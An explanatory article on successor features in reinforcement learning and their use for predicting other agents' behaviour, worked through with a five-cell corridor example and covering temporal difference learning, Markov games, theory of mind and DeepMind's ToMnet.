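# Successor features as predictions of what other agents will do

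## Agents, policies and theory of mind

Successor features are a tool from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn to act from rewards. Given a situation and a way of acting, they estimate how much of each measured thing (food eaten, doors opened, collisions) will follow, giving more weight to events that come sooner. An agent usually makes these estimates for its own way of acting, but it can substitute another agent's to predict what that agent will do and encounter. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) traces several algorithms for learning about, from and alongside other agents back to this substitution.

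Psychologists have studied how we predict the behaviour of others for much longer, under the name theory of mind. They ask how a person or an ape can predict what another will do without being able to observe its desires and beliefs.

### A corridor with food and water

Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Food is in cell 1, water is in cell 5, and an agent starts in cell 3. At each time step the agent moves one cell left or right, and the walk ends when it reaches the food or the water.

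The *state* is everything about the present that is needed to work out the probabilities of what comes next. Here the cell number is enough, since how the agent got there doesn't matter. The *actions* are left and right. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Always left" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step, and it defines the agent's goal. One agent might receive 1 for reaching the food and 0 otherwise, while another receives 1 for reaching the water and 0 otherwise. An agent that "wants food" is one with the first kind of reward, and it need not feel hunger.

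Rewards can come late, so the theory adds them up over the future and shrinks the distant ones. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, does the shrinking: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. The *value* of a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on,

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\dots \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi\right],$$

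where $R_1$ is the reward for the first step. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent that wants food and always goes left. From cell 2 it eats on its first step, so the value is 1. From cell 3 it eats on its second step, which makes 0.9, and from cell 4 the value is 0.81. Now let the same agent toss a coin at every step. The value of cell 3 drops to about 0.38, because half of its walks end at the water and many of the others dawdle. The corridor and the reward have stayed the same; only the policy differs. A value is always a value under some policy, and the same goes for every forecast of this family.

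An action also has a value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, which is the expected discounted sum if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. For the food-seeker that otherwise always goes left, stepping left from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and stepping right is worth 0.729, because the detour delays the food by two steps. A learner that knows these values can choose well by taking the action with the highest one.

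*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) gives three interpretations of the discount factor $\gamma$. The agent may care more about the near future, there may be a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the situation ends or changes, or discounting may only be a way to make learning less noisy. The second interpretation is the most natural for forecasts about other agents, because a prediction about someone's distant future is of little use if the scene will probably have changed by then.

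### Correcting a prediction with the next prediction

Anyone can compute these values by hand from a full description of the corridor, but a learner that has only its experience must estimate them. The standard method is *temporal difference learning*. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains it with a weatherman who forecasts each day how likely rain is on Saturday. Suppose he says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The ordinary way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare each day's forecast with the actual weather. The temporal difference method raises the prediction for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available, because Tuesday's forecast was based on more information.

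For values, the rule after a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $R$ is

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\left[R+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\right].$$

The bracket holds the temporal difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a new one that uses slightly more information. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. If the always-left agent starts in cell 3 with every estimate at zero and $\alpha=0.5$, nothing changes on the first walk until it reaches the food, when the estimate for cell 2 rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from cell 3 leads to a cell with a positive estimate, so the estimate for cell 3 rises to 0.225, and then the estimate for cell 2 rises to 0.75. A third walk brings cell 3 to 0.45. Information about the food spreads back one cell per walk, and the estimates approach their true values of 0.9 for cell 3 and 1 for cell 2.

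Sutton and Tanner (2004) describe the method as "learning a guess from a guess". This is a weakness early in learning, because the guess used to make the correction may itself be badly wrong. The advantage is that old knowledge carries over. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter with long practice in predicting how long the drive home will take. The commuter moves to a new office but still enters the highway at the same place. The predictions from the highway onwards remain good, so the commuter needs to learn only the new stretch, and can correct those estimates on reaching the highway without waiting to get home.

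Early work used the method to predict rewards, penalties and the outcomes of games. Sutton argued that the same procedure can learn to predict arbitrary events. Someone watching another agent walk down the corridor sees cells, food and water but never the reward, so they have no value for $R$ in the bracket above. If the onlooker replaces the reward with a visible event, such as "entered cell 2", they can learn from the other agent's steps.

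### Hidden facts and other agents

So far the agent has known everything relevant about its situation. Under *partial observability* it receives only an observation of the state, which may be incomplete or inaccurate. Suppose the agent in the corridor can see only its own cell and the cells next to it. From cell 3 it can see neither the food nor the water, so swapping them changes the state without changing its observation. The agent must then act on a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state based on what it has seen earlier. This belief can be false, and the agent may then walk the wrong way.

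Other agents bring a separate difficulty. A single-agent model has no special place for them. As Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out, they can only be part of the environment, like the walls, and the model therefore takes their behaviour to be fixed. A *Markov game* removes that restriction. It has a set of states, a separate set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule

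$$T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2, \dots, a_k),$$

which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the actions of all $k$ agents together. Put a second agent in cell 4 of the corridor and let two agents who bump into each other stay where they are. Whether "right" takes the first agent from cell 3 to cell 4 now depends on what its neighbour does at the same moment. Without some forecast of the neighbour, the first agent cannot say what its own action will do.

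Littman measured the effect of ignoring this in a simple two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. Some players learned by Q-learning, a temporal difference method for action values, which here took no account of the opponent's moves. Others learned with a variant that recorded the opponent's moves and prepared for the worst of them. A Q-learning player trained against a random opponent won 99.4% of its games against random play, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written strategy. Littman then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning players won no games against their challengers, while the players trained with the variant won 35% and 37.5%. The Q-learning players lost largely because they always did the same thing in the same position, and every fixed attack in this game has a perfect defence. A player that can predict its opponent therefore has a large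 advantage, but it will do badly if it relies on a fixed prediction and the opponent changes.

From here on, the *observer* is the system that predicts behaviour, and the *observed agent* is the agent whose behaviour it predicts. An observer need not act. An *ego agent* is an observer that also chooses its own actions.

### Theory of mind

The psychological term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who said that an individual has one if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because such states cannot be observed directly and because the system of inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

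Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high up, too far outside the bars, or behind a box. The trainer paused each tape near its end, set out two photographs and left the room. One photograph showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three of her mistakes came on the problem in which the actor had to lift cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

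Premack and Woodruff favoured the view that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out two other explanations. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or she might have picked what she would do herself in the actor's place. On the second explanation, which they called the empathy view, she still grasps the actor's purpose but infers nothing about what the actor knows. An artificial observer can also skip that inference by assuming that everyone with a given goal would act as it would.

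According to *Chimpanzee minds*, a chimpanzee probably forms a general concept of a "threat display" from pursed lips and bristling hair, and expects a charge to follow. It can do this from past behaviour alone, so accurate predictions do not show whether it also interprets the display in terms of mental states. The same is true of machines, and perhaps matters more for them because they can store far more past behaviour.

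The best-known test of reasoning about beliefs is the Sally-Anne test, a *false-belief test*. Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. Leslie (2000) explains that a correct answer requires the child to take into account both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. A child who considers only what Sally wants and where the marble really is will say "the box". The right answer is the basket, where Sally believes the marble is, and Leslie (1994) reports that numerous studies find children giving it by about the age of four. Researchers have since given artificial observers versions of the test laid out on a grid.

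An agent in the corridor can also have a false belief. Suppose an agent that wants food has seen it in cell 1 and now stands in cell 3, unable to see either end. Somebody then swaps the food and the water. An observer that tracks the agent's belief will predict a step to the left, while one that uses only the agent's goal and the food's true position will predict a step to the right.

### What an observer could forecast

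An agent that shares a world with others must predict what they will do without access to their rewards, beliefs or policies. It sees only their behaviour, which can have several explanations. One step left from cell 3 is equally consistent with an agent that wants food and knows where the food is, one that wants water and wrongly believes it is in cell 1, and one that moves at random. More steps will help identify the random agent, but steps to the left cannot distinguish the other two until the agent finds out what is in cell 1 and reacts.

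In practice, the observer has usually watched other agents before. *Meta-learning* makes use of this experience by training a system on many small learning problems instead of one large one, so that it can solve a new problem from very little data. Here each problem is one agent. The observer sees a few of the agent's steps and forecasts the rest, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. By repeating this with thousands of agents, the observer learns about the population, including how to interpret a small sample of an agent's behavior.

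Suppose half of the agents in training sought food and stepped left 90% of the time, while the other half sought water and stepped right 90% of the time. A new agent steps left once, from cell 3 to cell 2. The odds are now nine to one that it seeks food, and a well-trained observer's predictions should reflect those odds. An observer that had not been trained on these agents could infer almost nothing from a single step. But if the new agent comes from a population unlike the one in training, that training will mislead the observer.

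A forecast can be about another agent's *next action* or its *final goal*. In the example, the chance of another step left is 82%, and the chance that the agent ends up at the food is about 91%. The two figures differ because an agent can step the wrong way and still arrive. A forecast of the next action can be checked one step later, but it looks only one step ahead. A forecast of the goal looks further ahead but leaves out the route. An ego agent that has to pass through cell 4 needs to know whether the other agent will be there, and it can't work that out from the goal alone. An agent that goes straight from cell 3 to the food never enters cell 4, while one that wanders may enter it twice before reaching the food.

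This is a reason to forecast the *places visited*, meaning how often the agent will be in each cell from now on, with earlier visits counting for more. An observer could estimate this by simulating the corridor step by step with a guess at the other agent's policy. Carvalho and colleagues contrast such a predictive model, which can be used to answer almost any question about the future given enough computing time, with a stored prediction, which covers only certain questions but is available immediately. Successor features are stored predictions that extend the count from places to anything the observer can measure along the way.

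## Successor features of another agent's policy

Someone who watches an agent walk along the corridor can record which cells it enters and when. The *successor representation* is a forecast of that record. For a policy $\pi$ and a current state $s$, it gives the expected number of future visits to each state $\tilde s$, with later visits counting for less:

$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=\tilde s]\ \middle|\ s_0=s,\ \text{follow } \pi\right].$$

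The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Dayan (1993) introduced the successor representation in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that a learner should treat two states as similar if similar states follow them. Two cells on either side of a wall are close together on a map, but an agent may need a long walk to get from one to the other, so their successor representations will differ.

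An agent that always goes right from cell 3 enters cell 4 on its first step and cell 5 on its second, so with $\gamma=0.9$ again, its forecast for the five cells is $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0.9)$. The forecast for an agent that tosses a coin at every step is about $(0.38, 0.84, 0.76, 0.84, 0.38)$. These forecasts follow Carvalho and colleagues, who count a cell only when the agent arrives in it. Jensen also counts the starting cell, which would change the first forecast to $(0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81)$.

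Multiplying each entry by the reward for entering that cell, and adding up, gives the value of the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{\tilde s}M^{\pi}(s,\tilde s)\,R(\tilde s).$$

The coin-tosser's 0.38 for cell 1 is therefore also the value found earlier for a coin-tossing agent that wants food. If each entry into a middle cell reduced this agent's reward by 0.05, the value would drop to about 0.26. Calculating this takes one line of arithmetic and no new simulation.

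The forecast obeys a recursion of the same form as the one for values,

$$M^{\pi}(s,\tilde s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[s'=\tilde s]+\gamma M^{\pi}(s',\tilde s)\right],$$

so temporal difference learning works here too, with "entered cell $\tilde s$" in place of the reward and one error for each cell. There is also a closed form. Let $T^{\pi}(s,s')=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step under the policy. Then

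$$M^{\pi}=T^{\pi}+\gamma (T^{\pi})^2+\gamma^2 (T^{\pi})^3+\dots=T^{\pi}(I-\gamma T^{\pi})^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The policy and the layout of the corridor both enter through $T^{\pi}$, already multiplied together. A change in either one changes $M$, usually in many entries at once.

### From places to features

The successor representation has one number for every pair of states, or 25 in the corridor and 100 million on a grid of 10,000 cells. An observer rarely wants that much detail. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) replaced the list of states with a short list of *features* $\phi(s,a,s')$, which are measured aspects of a step. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of picking up an object, going through a door and knocking into something.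 In the corridor, we use $\phi=(\text{food},\text{water})$, so a step onto the food has features $(1,0)$, a step onto the water $(0,1)$ and every other step $(0,0)$.

*Successor features* are the expected discounted sum of these measurements after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1+\gamma\,\phi_2+\gamma^2\phi_3+\dots \mid \text{take } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\right],$$

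where $\phi_1$ holds the features of the first step, $\phi_2$ those of the second, and so on.

If there is one feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent enters that state, $\psi$ is the successor representation again. The recursion is

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^{\pi}(s',a')\right],$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy chooses in $s'$.

The agent that always goes right reaches the water in one step from cell 4, so $\psi(4,\text{right})=(0,1)$. The step from cell 3 to cell 4 has features $(0,0)$, so the recursion gives $\psi(3,\text{right})=(0,0)+0.9\times(0,1)=(0,0.9)$. If the agent instead steps left once from cell 3 and then follows its usual policy, it enters cells 2, 3, 4 and 5 in that order and drinks on its fourth step, so $\psi(3,\text{left})=(0,0.9^3)=(0,0.729)$.

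Preferences enter separately. Suppose that an agent's reward for a step is a weighted sum of the features, $r=\phi^{\top}w$, where the *preference vector* $w$ holds the weights. Since $w$ is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1^{\top}w+\gamma\,\phi_2^{\top}w+\dots\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1+\gamma\,\phi_2+\dots\right]^{\top}w=\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}w.$$

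The value of an action splits into a part that depends on behaviour and surroundings, $\psi$, and a part that depends on taste, $w$.

Barreto and colleagues remark that the weighted sum is no real restriction, because the reward itself could be one of the features. This is true for an agent that receives the reward, but an observer doesn't receive it and has to hope that its features include whatever the other agent cares about. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this dependence on the chosen features as a curse. If the agent in the corridor is looking for shade in cell 4, no weighting of food and water will describe its reward. The forecast of food and water can still be correct, because $\psi$ depends on what the agent does, not why.

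### Whose policy and whose preferences

Nothing in these definitions requires $\pi$ to be the policy of the system that computes $\psi$, so an observer can put in the policy of the agent it is watching. To learn $\psi$ for that policy, the observer applies the temporal difference rule to the agent's steps. After seeing the agent take action $a$ from $s$ to $s'$ and then choose $a'$, it updates

$$\psi(s,a)\leftarrow\psi(s,a)+\alpha\left[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi(s',a')-\psi(s,a)\right].$$

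The next action $a'$ has to be the one the observed agent chose, even if the observer would have chosen differently. The estimates for stepping right build up over repeated walks, as the food-seeker's values did earlier.

The 0.729 for stepping left is harder to obtain, because the record of an agent that always goes right never includes that step. The observer has to know the corridor's layout or have taken the step itself, and also has to know what the agent would do in cell 2.

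The meaning of the product $\psi^{\top}w$ depends on whose preferences $w$ the observer uses. With the observed agent's own preferences, say $(0,1)$, the product is each action's value to that agent, which is 0.9 for stepping right from cell 3 and 0.729 for stepping left. If agents tend to choose actions they value more, this explains why the agent goes right. *PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) models observed agents this way, with the probability of an action rising with its value.

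When $w$ holds an ego agent's preferences, the product is the value to the ego agent of taking the first action and then copying the observed agent. An ego agent that wants only food, $w=(1,0)$, gets 0 for either action in cell 3. One that values food at 1 and water at 0.5 gets 0.45 from copying the walk to the right, but could get 0.9 by going left on its own.

The copying score assumes that the ego agent can take the other agent's place, with the same moves available and the same effects. It also doesn't account for the other agent's presence. If both agents want the water and there is only enough for one, copying still scores 0.9, but an ego agent that walks one cell behind its rival will get nothing. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) handles agents that act at the same time by averaging one agent's successor features over what it expects the others to do.

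Carvalho and colleagues divide the work that builds on this substitution into learning *about*, *from* and *with* other agents. Their example of learning about others is ToMnet, the observer in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), which uses an agent's past behaviour to predict its successor representation, its next action and the object it will consume. For learning from others, they cite Filos and colleagues, whose ego agent estimates several other agents' successor features and uses them to pursue its own goals.

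In *UneVEn* (2020), agents learning as a team hold successor features for a range of tasks related to their real one and use them to try out joint behaviour they might otherwise miss. Carvalho and colleagues report better exploration and better results on new tasks, including in the video game StarCraft. This work is less closely related to predicting others, since the policies are the team's own and no agent has to predict what a stranger will do.

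### Other forecasts, and what the sum leaves out

A prediction of the *next action* describes the policy in only one state. An agent that steps right from cell 3 and back from cell 4 moves between the two cells forever. In cell 3 it takes the same next action as the agent heading for the water, but its successor features are $(0,0)$.

A *value function* covers the same time horizon as $\psi$ but gives only one number. An agent that likes food and water equally has a value of 0.9 in cell 3 whether its policy takes it left or right. The successor features distinguish the two policies because they are $(0.9,0)$ for one and $(0,0.9)$ for the other. The observer can also learn them without knowing the agent's rewards.

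A *full trajectory model*, the step-by-step simulation mentioned earlier, also gives the agent's position after exactly two steps, which $\psi$ does not. An intermediate option is the *successor model*, which Carvalho and colleagues discuss. It multiplies the successor representation by $1-\gamma$ to get a probability distribution over future places. Suppose that the scene has a 10% chance of changing after every step, and that the agent heading right stays at the water once it gets there. Its forecast from cell 3 is then 1 for cell 4 and $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$ for cell 5. Multiplying these values by $1-\gamma=0.1$ gives a 10% probability that the agent will be in cell 4 when the scene changes, and a 90% probability that it will be in cell 5.

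The price of such a short summary is that quite different futures can have the same sum:

- The *exact timing* disappears. A water entry of 0.81 fits a certain drink on the third step, and it also fits an 81% chance of a drink on the first step and none later.
- The *order* of events can disappear too. The pair $(0.9,1)$ fits an agent that drinks on its first step and eats on its second. It fits equally well an agent that finds both on its first step, except that the food is missing on one walk in ten.
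- *Joint events* are lost. An agent that tosses a coin in cell 3 and then keeps to its direction has the features $(0.45,0.45)$ there. In a different layout the same pair could belong to an agent that finds food and water together on the second step of half its walks, and nothing on the others. The first agent always gets something and never gets both.

Joint events, such as collisions, may matter most to an ego agent. Even if both agents are certain to pass through cell 4, their separate forecasts don't show whether they will be there at the same time. The designer can add "collision" to the list of features so that $\psi$ forecasts collisions directly, but must do so before learning starts. The resulting forecast depends on both agents' behaviour.

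### One network for many policies

So far every observed agent needs its own $\psi$. Borsa and colleagues avoid this by feeding the policy to the network as one more input. A *policy-encoding mapping* $e$ turns a policy into a vector $z=e(\pi)$, and a single network estimates the *universal successor features* $\psi(s,a,z)$ for all of them. The score of an action becomes

$$Q(s,a,w,z)=\psi(s,a,z)^{\top}w.$$

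Here $z$ determines which agent's behaviour is predicted, and $w$ determines whose preferences are used to evaluate it. If both come from the observed agent, the result is the value of that agent's policy under its own preferences. If $w$ comes from the ego agent instead, the result is the value to the ego agent of copying the observed agent's policy.

Borsa and colleagues encode a policy as the preferences it serves best, so "always right" receives the code $(0,1)$. They argue that rewards can represent policies because every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and every deterministic policy is optimal for some reward, such as one that penalises all other actions. In practice, the codes cover only policies that are optimal for some weighting of the chosen features. Recent work keeps the general scheme. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) uses the same kind of mapping from policies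 to vectors, and *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* defines universal successor features directly as those of optimal policies.

This is convenient for an agent that is learning about its own possible goals, but it requires an observer to assume that everyone else acts optimally. The coin-tosser has no useful code, because its policy is optimal only for an agent that cares about nothing, and every policy is optimal for such an agent. An agent that walks left because it wrongly believes that the water is in cell 1 would get the code of a food-seeker. The forecast of its walk may be correct, but the preferences attributed to the agent are wrong. ToMnet doesn't need to assume optimality, because it computes an agent's code from past behaviour.

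A network trained on some codes will also be used on others, where it can only interpolate. This works if agents with similar preferences have similar successor features, but often they don't. In cell 3, an agent with preferences $(0.51,0.49)$ goes left and has the features $(0.9,0)$, while one with preferences $(0.49,0.51)$ goes right and has $(0,0.9)$. Borsa and colleagues point out that a good estimate of the successor features for one task in principle gives no information about those of the policy that solves a neighbouring task.

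The guarantee proved for new tasks only limits how much reward an agent loses by relying on the policies it knows. The loss is small when some known policy solves a similar task and the estimates of $\psi$ are accurate. In the example, the agent with preferences $(0.51,0.49)$ gets 0.459 if it goes left and 0.441 if it wrongly goes right, so it loses only 0.018 by making the mistake. But an observer that makes the same mistake predicts that the agent will go to the wrong end of the corridor.

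An observer that knows nothing about the policy can still ask which futures are possible. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the successor features of all policies at once. In cell 3 the result would be a triangle with corners at $(0.9,0)$, $(0,0.9)$ and $(0,0)$, where the last corner is for agents that wander in the middle forever. A forecast of $(0.9,0.9)$ lies outside the triangle, so no agent could fulfil it. The method requires an accurate model of the environment and, according to the paper, does not scale to large environments.

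### When the agent's taste changes

Barreto and colleagues motivate the preference vector with an animal that is sometimes thirsty and sometimes hungry. Suppose the observed agent has always gone right for water, but its preferences now switch from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and somebody tells the observer about the switch.

The observer multiplies its stored features by the new preferences and gets 0 for both actions in cell 3. This is correct for the old policy, since walking right is worth nothing to a hungry agent. But if the agent knows where the food is, it will now turn left, and its true successor features for that step are $(0.9,0)$. The observer's stored features for cell 3 will remain $(0,0.9)$ until it relearns them. Successor features let the observer re-evaluate a fixed policy under new preferences, but they do not predict how the policy will change.

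One can predict the change by assuming that the agent will take the action with the higher value under the new rewards, but only where its old behaviour had some chance of leading to the thing that has become valuable. The method fails in cell 3 because both actions have a value of 0. It works for an agent that used to move left or right at random with equal probability. That agent's stored features give a step left a value of 0.60 and a step right a value of 0.15, because its old walks sometimes ended at the food.

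Simulations of agents in mazes show the same pattern. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) let an agent explore a maze at random, learn its successor representation, and then discover a reward in one place. The agent found the shortest path without further practice. In another task, the agent made many trips to one reward before they introduced it to a larger one elsewhere. It kept heading for the smaller reward because its stored policy never led to the new place, and no setting of the learning parameters helped. Jensen reports a similar failure in a small maze, where an agent ignored a large new reward in the bottom left corner because its old policy rarely went there, even after first turning left.

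These agents were forecasting their own behaviour, but an observer forecasting another agent's behaviour will fail in the same way, because the failure follows from the definition of $\psi$.

Russek and colleagues fixed this with replay. Between decisions, their modified agent replayed 10,000 remembered steps and updated each forecast as if it would take the best next action under the new rewards. It then chose the path to the larger reward. An observer could replay another agent's steps in the same way, but it would have to know the agent's new preferences and assume that the agent pursues them competently. Inverse planning makes a similar assumption when it infers beliefs and desires by finding the ones that would make the observed actions sensible.

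Universal successor features let the observer adapt faster. It changes the code from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and if the network has trained on food-seekers, it immediately returns $(0.9,0)$ for a step left. But if no one tells the observer that the other agent has started seeking food, its first evidence may be the step left that it was supposed to predict.

### When a wall appears

Now suppose the agent's taste stays the same, but there is a wall between cells 4 and 5. If the agent keeps trying to go right and stays where it is when it hits the wall, it will never drink, and its true successor features in cells 3 and 4 are $(0,0)$.

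An observer that learns by temporal differences is surprisingly slow to learn this. Its stored water entry for stepping right from cell 4 is 1. When the agent bumps into the wall and stays in cell 4, the update compares 1 with $0+0.9\times 1$, because the forecast for the next moment is the same outdated number. With $\alpha=0.5$ the entry drops to 0.95, and after ten bumps it is still about 0.60. The entry for stepping right from cell 3 remains at 0.9, since the observer can correct it only when it sees the agent take that step again.

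Russek and colleagues also simulated this case by blocking the shortest path in a maze and letting the agent experience the barrier only from the cell next to it. The forecasts for cells further back did not change, so on its next trip the agent would have walked up to the barrier before looking for a detour. A second version of the agent stored the one-step transition probabilities and its own policy, and recomputed $M$ from them before each decision. It took the detour at once, because the barrier changes only a small part of $T^{\pi}$ and the matrix formula carries the change to all the other cells. But it still failed the task with the larger reward, where its stored policy was outdated. Humans also seem to find changes in layout harder. In an experiment Jensen cites, people adapted more readily to new rewards than to new transitions.

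A policy code does not help the observer account for the wall if the network learned all its forecasts in the open corridor. The observer does better if it keeps a map and a model of the agent's policy separately and combines them for each forecast, though this takes more computation. Its forecasts may still be wrong, because a thirsty agent will probably not push against a wall for long. If the agent turns round and settles for the food, its policy has changed too, and even an observer with a perfect map will keep predicting that the agent stays stuck in cell 4 until it learns what the agent now does there.

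## Learning a model of unfamiliar agents by meta-learning

The codes for universal successor features came from known preferences. ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Machine Theory of Mind*, instead computes an agent's code from recordings of its past behaviour. Its results date from 2018, and newer systems have outperformed it in several comparisons, but many of them still build on its design.

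### Three networks

During training, the observer observes one agent at a time. It receives recordings of a few of the agent's past episodes in different gridworlds, and the beginning of a current episode in a new one. It uses these to predict what the agent will do next. It never receives the agent's rewards, policy or name.

The *character net* reads the past episodes. It turns each recording $\tau_j$ into a vector and adds up the vectors:

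$$e_{\text{char}}=\sum_{j}f_{\theta}(\tau_j).$$

The sum is the *character embedding*, a summary of how this agent tends to behave. In the larger experiments it has eight entries.

The *mental state net* reads the current episode up to the previous step, along with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental}}=g_{\phi}(\tau_{\text{current}},\,e_{\text{char}}).$$

Its output keeps the shape of the map, with 32 numbers for each of the 121 cells of an 11×11 grid.

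The *prediction net* takes both embeddings and the current state. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object (by stepping on it) before the episode ends, and the successor representation for the discount factors 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99.

In the corridor, the character embedding might record that an agent usually ends up at the food, while the mental state embedding might record that it has already been to cell 2 in the current episode and turned back. But training doesn't force the embeddings to split the information this way. The only reason to expect the character embedding to hold lasting traits is that it is computed only from past episodes, so it can't change during the current one.

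### Learning from finished walks

For actions and objects, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. For the successor representation, the target is a record of the cells that the agent visited from time $t$ until the episode ended at time $T$,

$$SR_{\gamma}(s)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+k}=s],$$

where $Z$ makes the entries add up to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy between this record and the network's forecast $\widehat{SR}$, summed over the three discount factors:

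$$\mathcal{L}_{SR}=-\sum_{\gamma}\sum_{s}SR_{\gamma}(s)\log\widehat{SR}_{\gamma}(s).$$

This version counts the agent's current cell. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that heads right from cell 3 of the corridor visits cells 3, 4 and 5 with weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Dividing these weights by their sum gives a target of about $(0,0,0.37,0.33,0.30)$.

ToMnet therefore fits its successor representations to observed walks and does not use temporal differences. It checks its predictions only after a walk has ended. This delay matters little here because episodes last at most 51 steps, and it means the network never has to learn from its own inaccurate predictions. But ToMnet can't learn from unfinished recordings, or use the end of one walk to correct its predictions for the start of another.

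Dividing by $Z$ also removes the total number of discounted visits, so multiplying the forecast by rewards no longer gives the value of the policy. And because each walk is divided separately, short walks get more weight. Suppose an agent in cell 4 goes straight to the water half the time and straight to the food the other half. The best forecast under ToMnet's loss gives cell 4 a share of 0.41, but cell 4's share of all expected discounted visits is 0.37. The forecast still shows where the agent is likely to go, but it isn't quite the successor representation that Dayan defined.

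### Prior and posterior

Rabinowitz and colleagues call the network's trained weights a *general theory of mind* and the embeddings an *agent-specific* one. The weights correspond to a Bayesian prior, which is what the observer predicts about any agent before seeing it act, and the embeddings correspond to the posterior after watching a particular agent.

ToMnet's weights stay fixed after training. The observer runs recordings of a new agent through the character net and immediately gets an updated forecast. Inverse planning has to start a new search for each agent, whereas ToMnet does most of its computation during training. Its prior comes from the agents it was trained on.

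### Random agents

The first experiment was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the right answer. They created agents that ignored their surroundings and moved up, down, left or right, or stayed put, with fixed probabilities. They drew each agent's five probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across the actions. With $\alpha=0.01$, most agents nearly always repeat one action, while with $\alpha=3$ they mix their actions.

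Each value of $\alpha$ defined a "species" of agents, and a separate ToMnet was trained on 1,000 agents from each species. Each ToMnet received zero to ten single steps by an agent, each from a different gridworld, and predicted that agent's first step in a new one. This version had no mental state net, and it used a recurrent network instead of a sum to combine the past steps.

If an agent has taken action $a$ on $n_a$ out of $N$ occasions, the Bayes-optimal probability that it will do so next time is

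$$\frac{n_a+\alpha}{N+5\alpha}.$$

After a single step to the left, the chance of another is 96% for $\alpha=0.01$ and 25% for $\alpha=3$. After five steps to the left, the chances are 99% and 40%. ToMnet's estimates came close to the optimal ones, but they were worse when it was tested on a species it hadn't been trained on, as the formula predicts. For example, after one step by an agent with $\alpha=3$, an observer trained on $\alpha=0.01$ will put the chance of a repeat at 96% instead of 25%.

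Another ToMnet, trained on both kinds of agent, learned to infer which kind it was observing. If the two kinds are equally common, two steps in the same direction raise the probability that the agent is near-deterministic from 50% to 79%, and two steps in different directions lower it to 5%. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted to show that the first step in reasoning about other agents is an ordinary inference problem. They did not find it surprising that a neural network can learn this kind of inference.

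### Agents with goals

In the second experiment, the agents pursued rewards in 11×11 gridworlds, each with four objects and up to four random walls. Consuming any object ended the episode. Each agent's rewards for the four objects were again drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.01$, so for most agents only one object had a substantial reward. The penalty was 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents saw the whole map and planned optimally.

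ToMnet took as input an agent's path to an object in one gridworld and the starting state of another. It then predicted the agent's next action in the second gridworld, the object the agent would consume and the agent's successor representation. The predictions looked right in the example mazes, but there are no accuracy figures for this part of the experiment.

In a second version, ToMnet received only one step from each of up to ten past episodes. Its predictions improved with the number of steps. Even with none, they were better than chance, because all these agents share some habits, such as moving away from corners. ToMnet also predicted that an agent walled in with a single object would consume it whatever its preferences, since this ends the episode and avoids the penalty for further moves.

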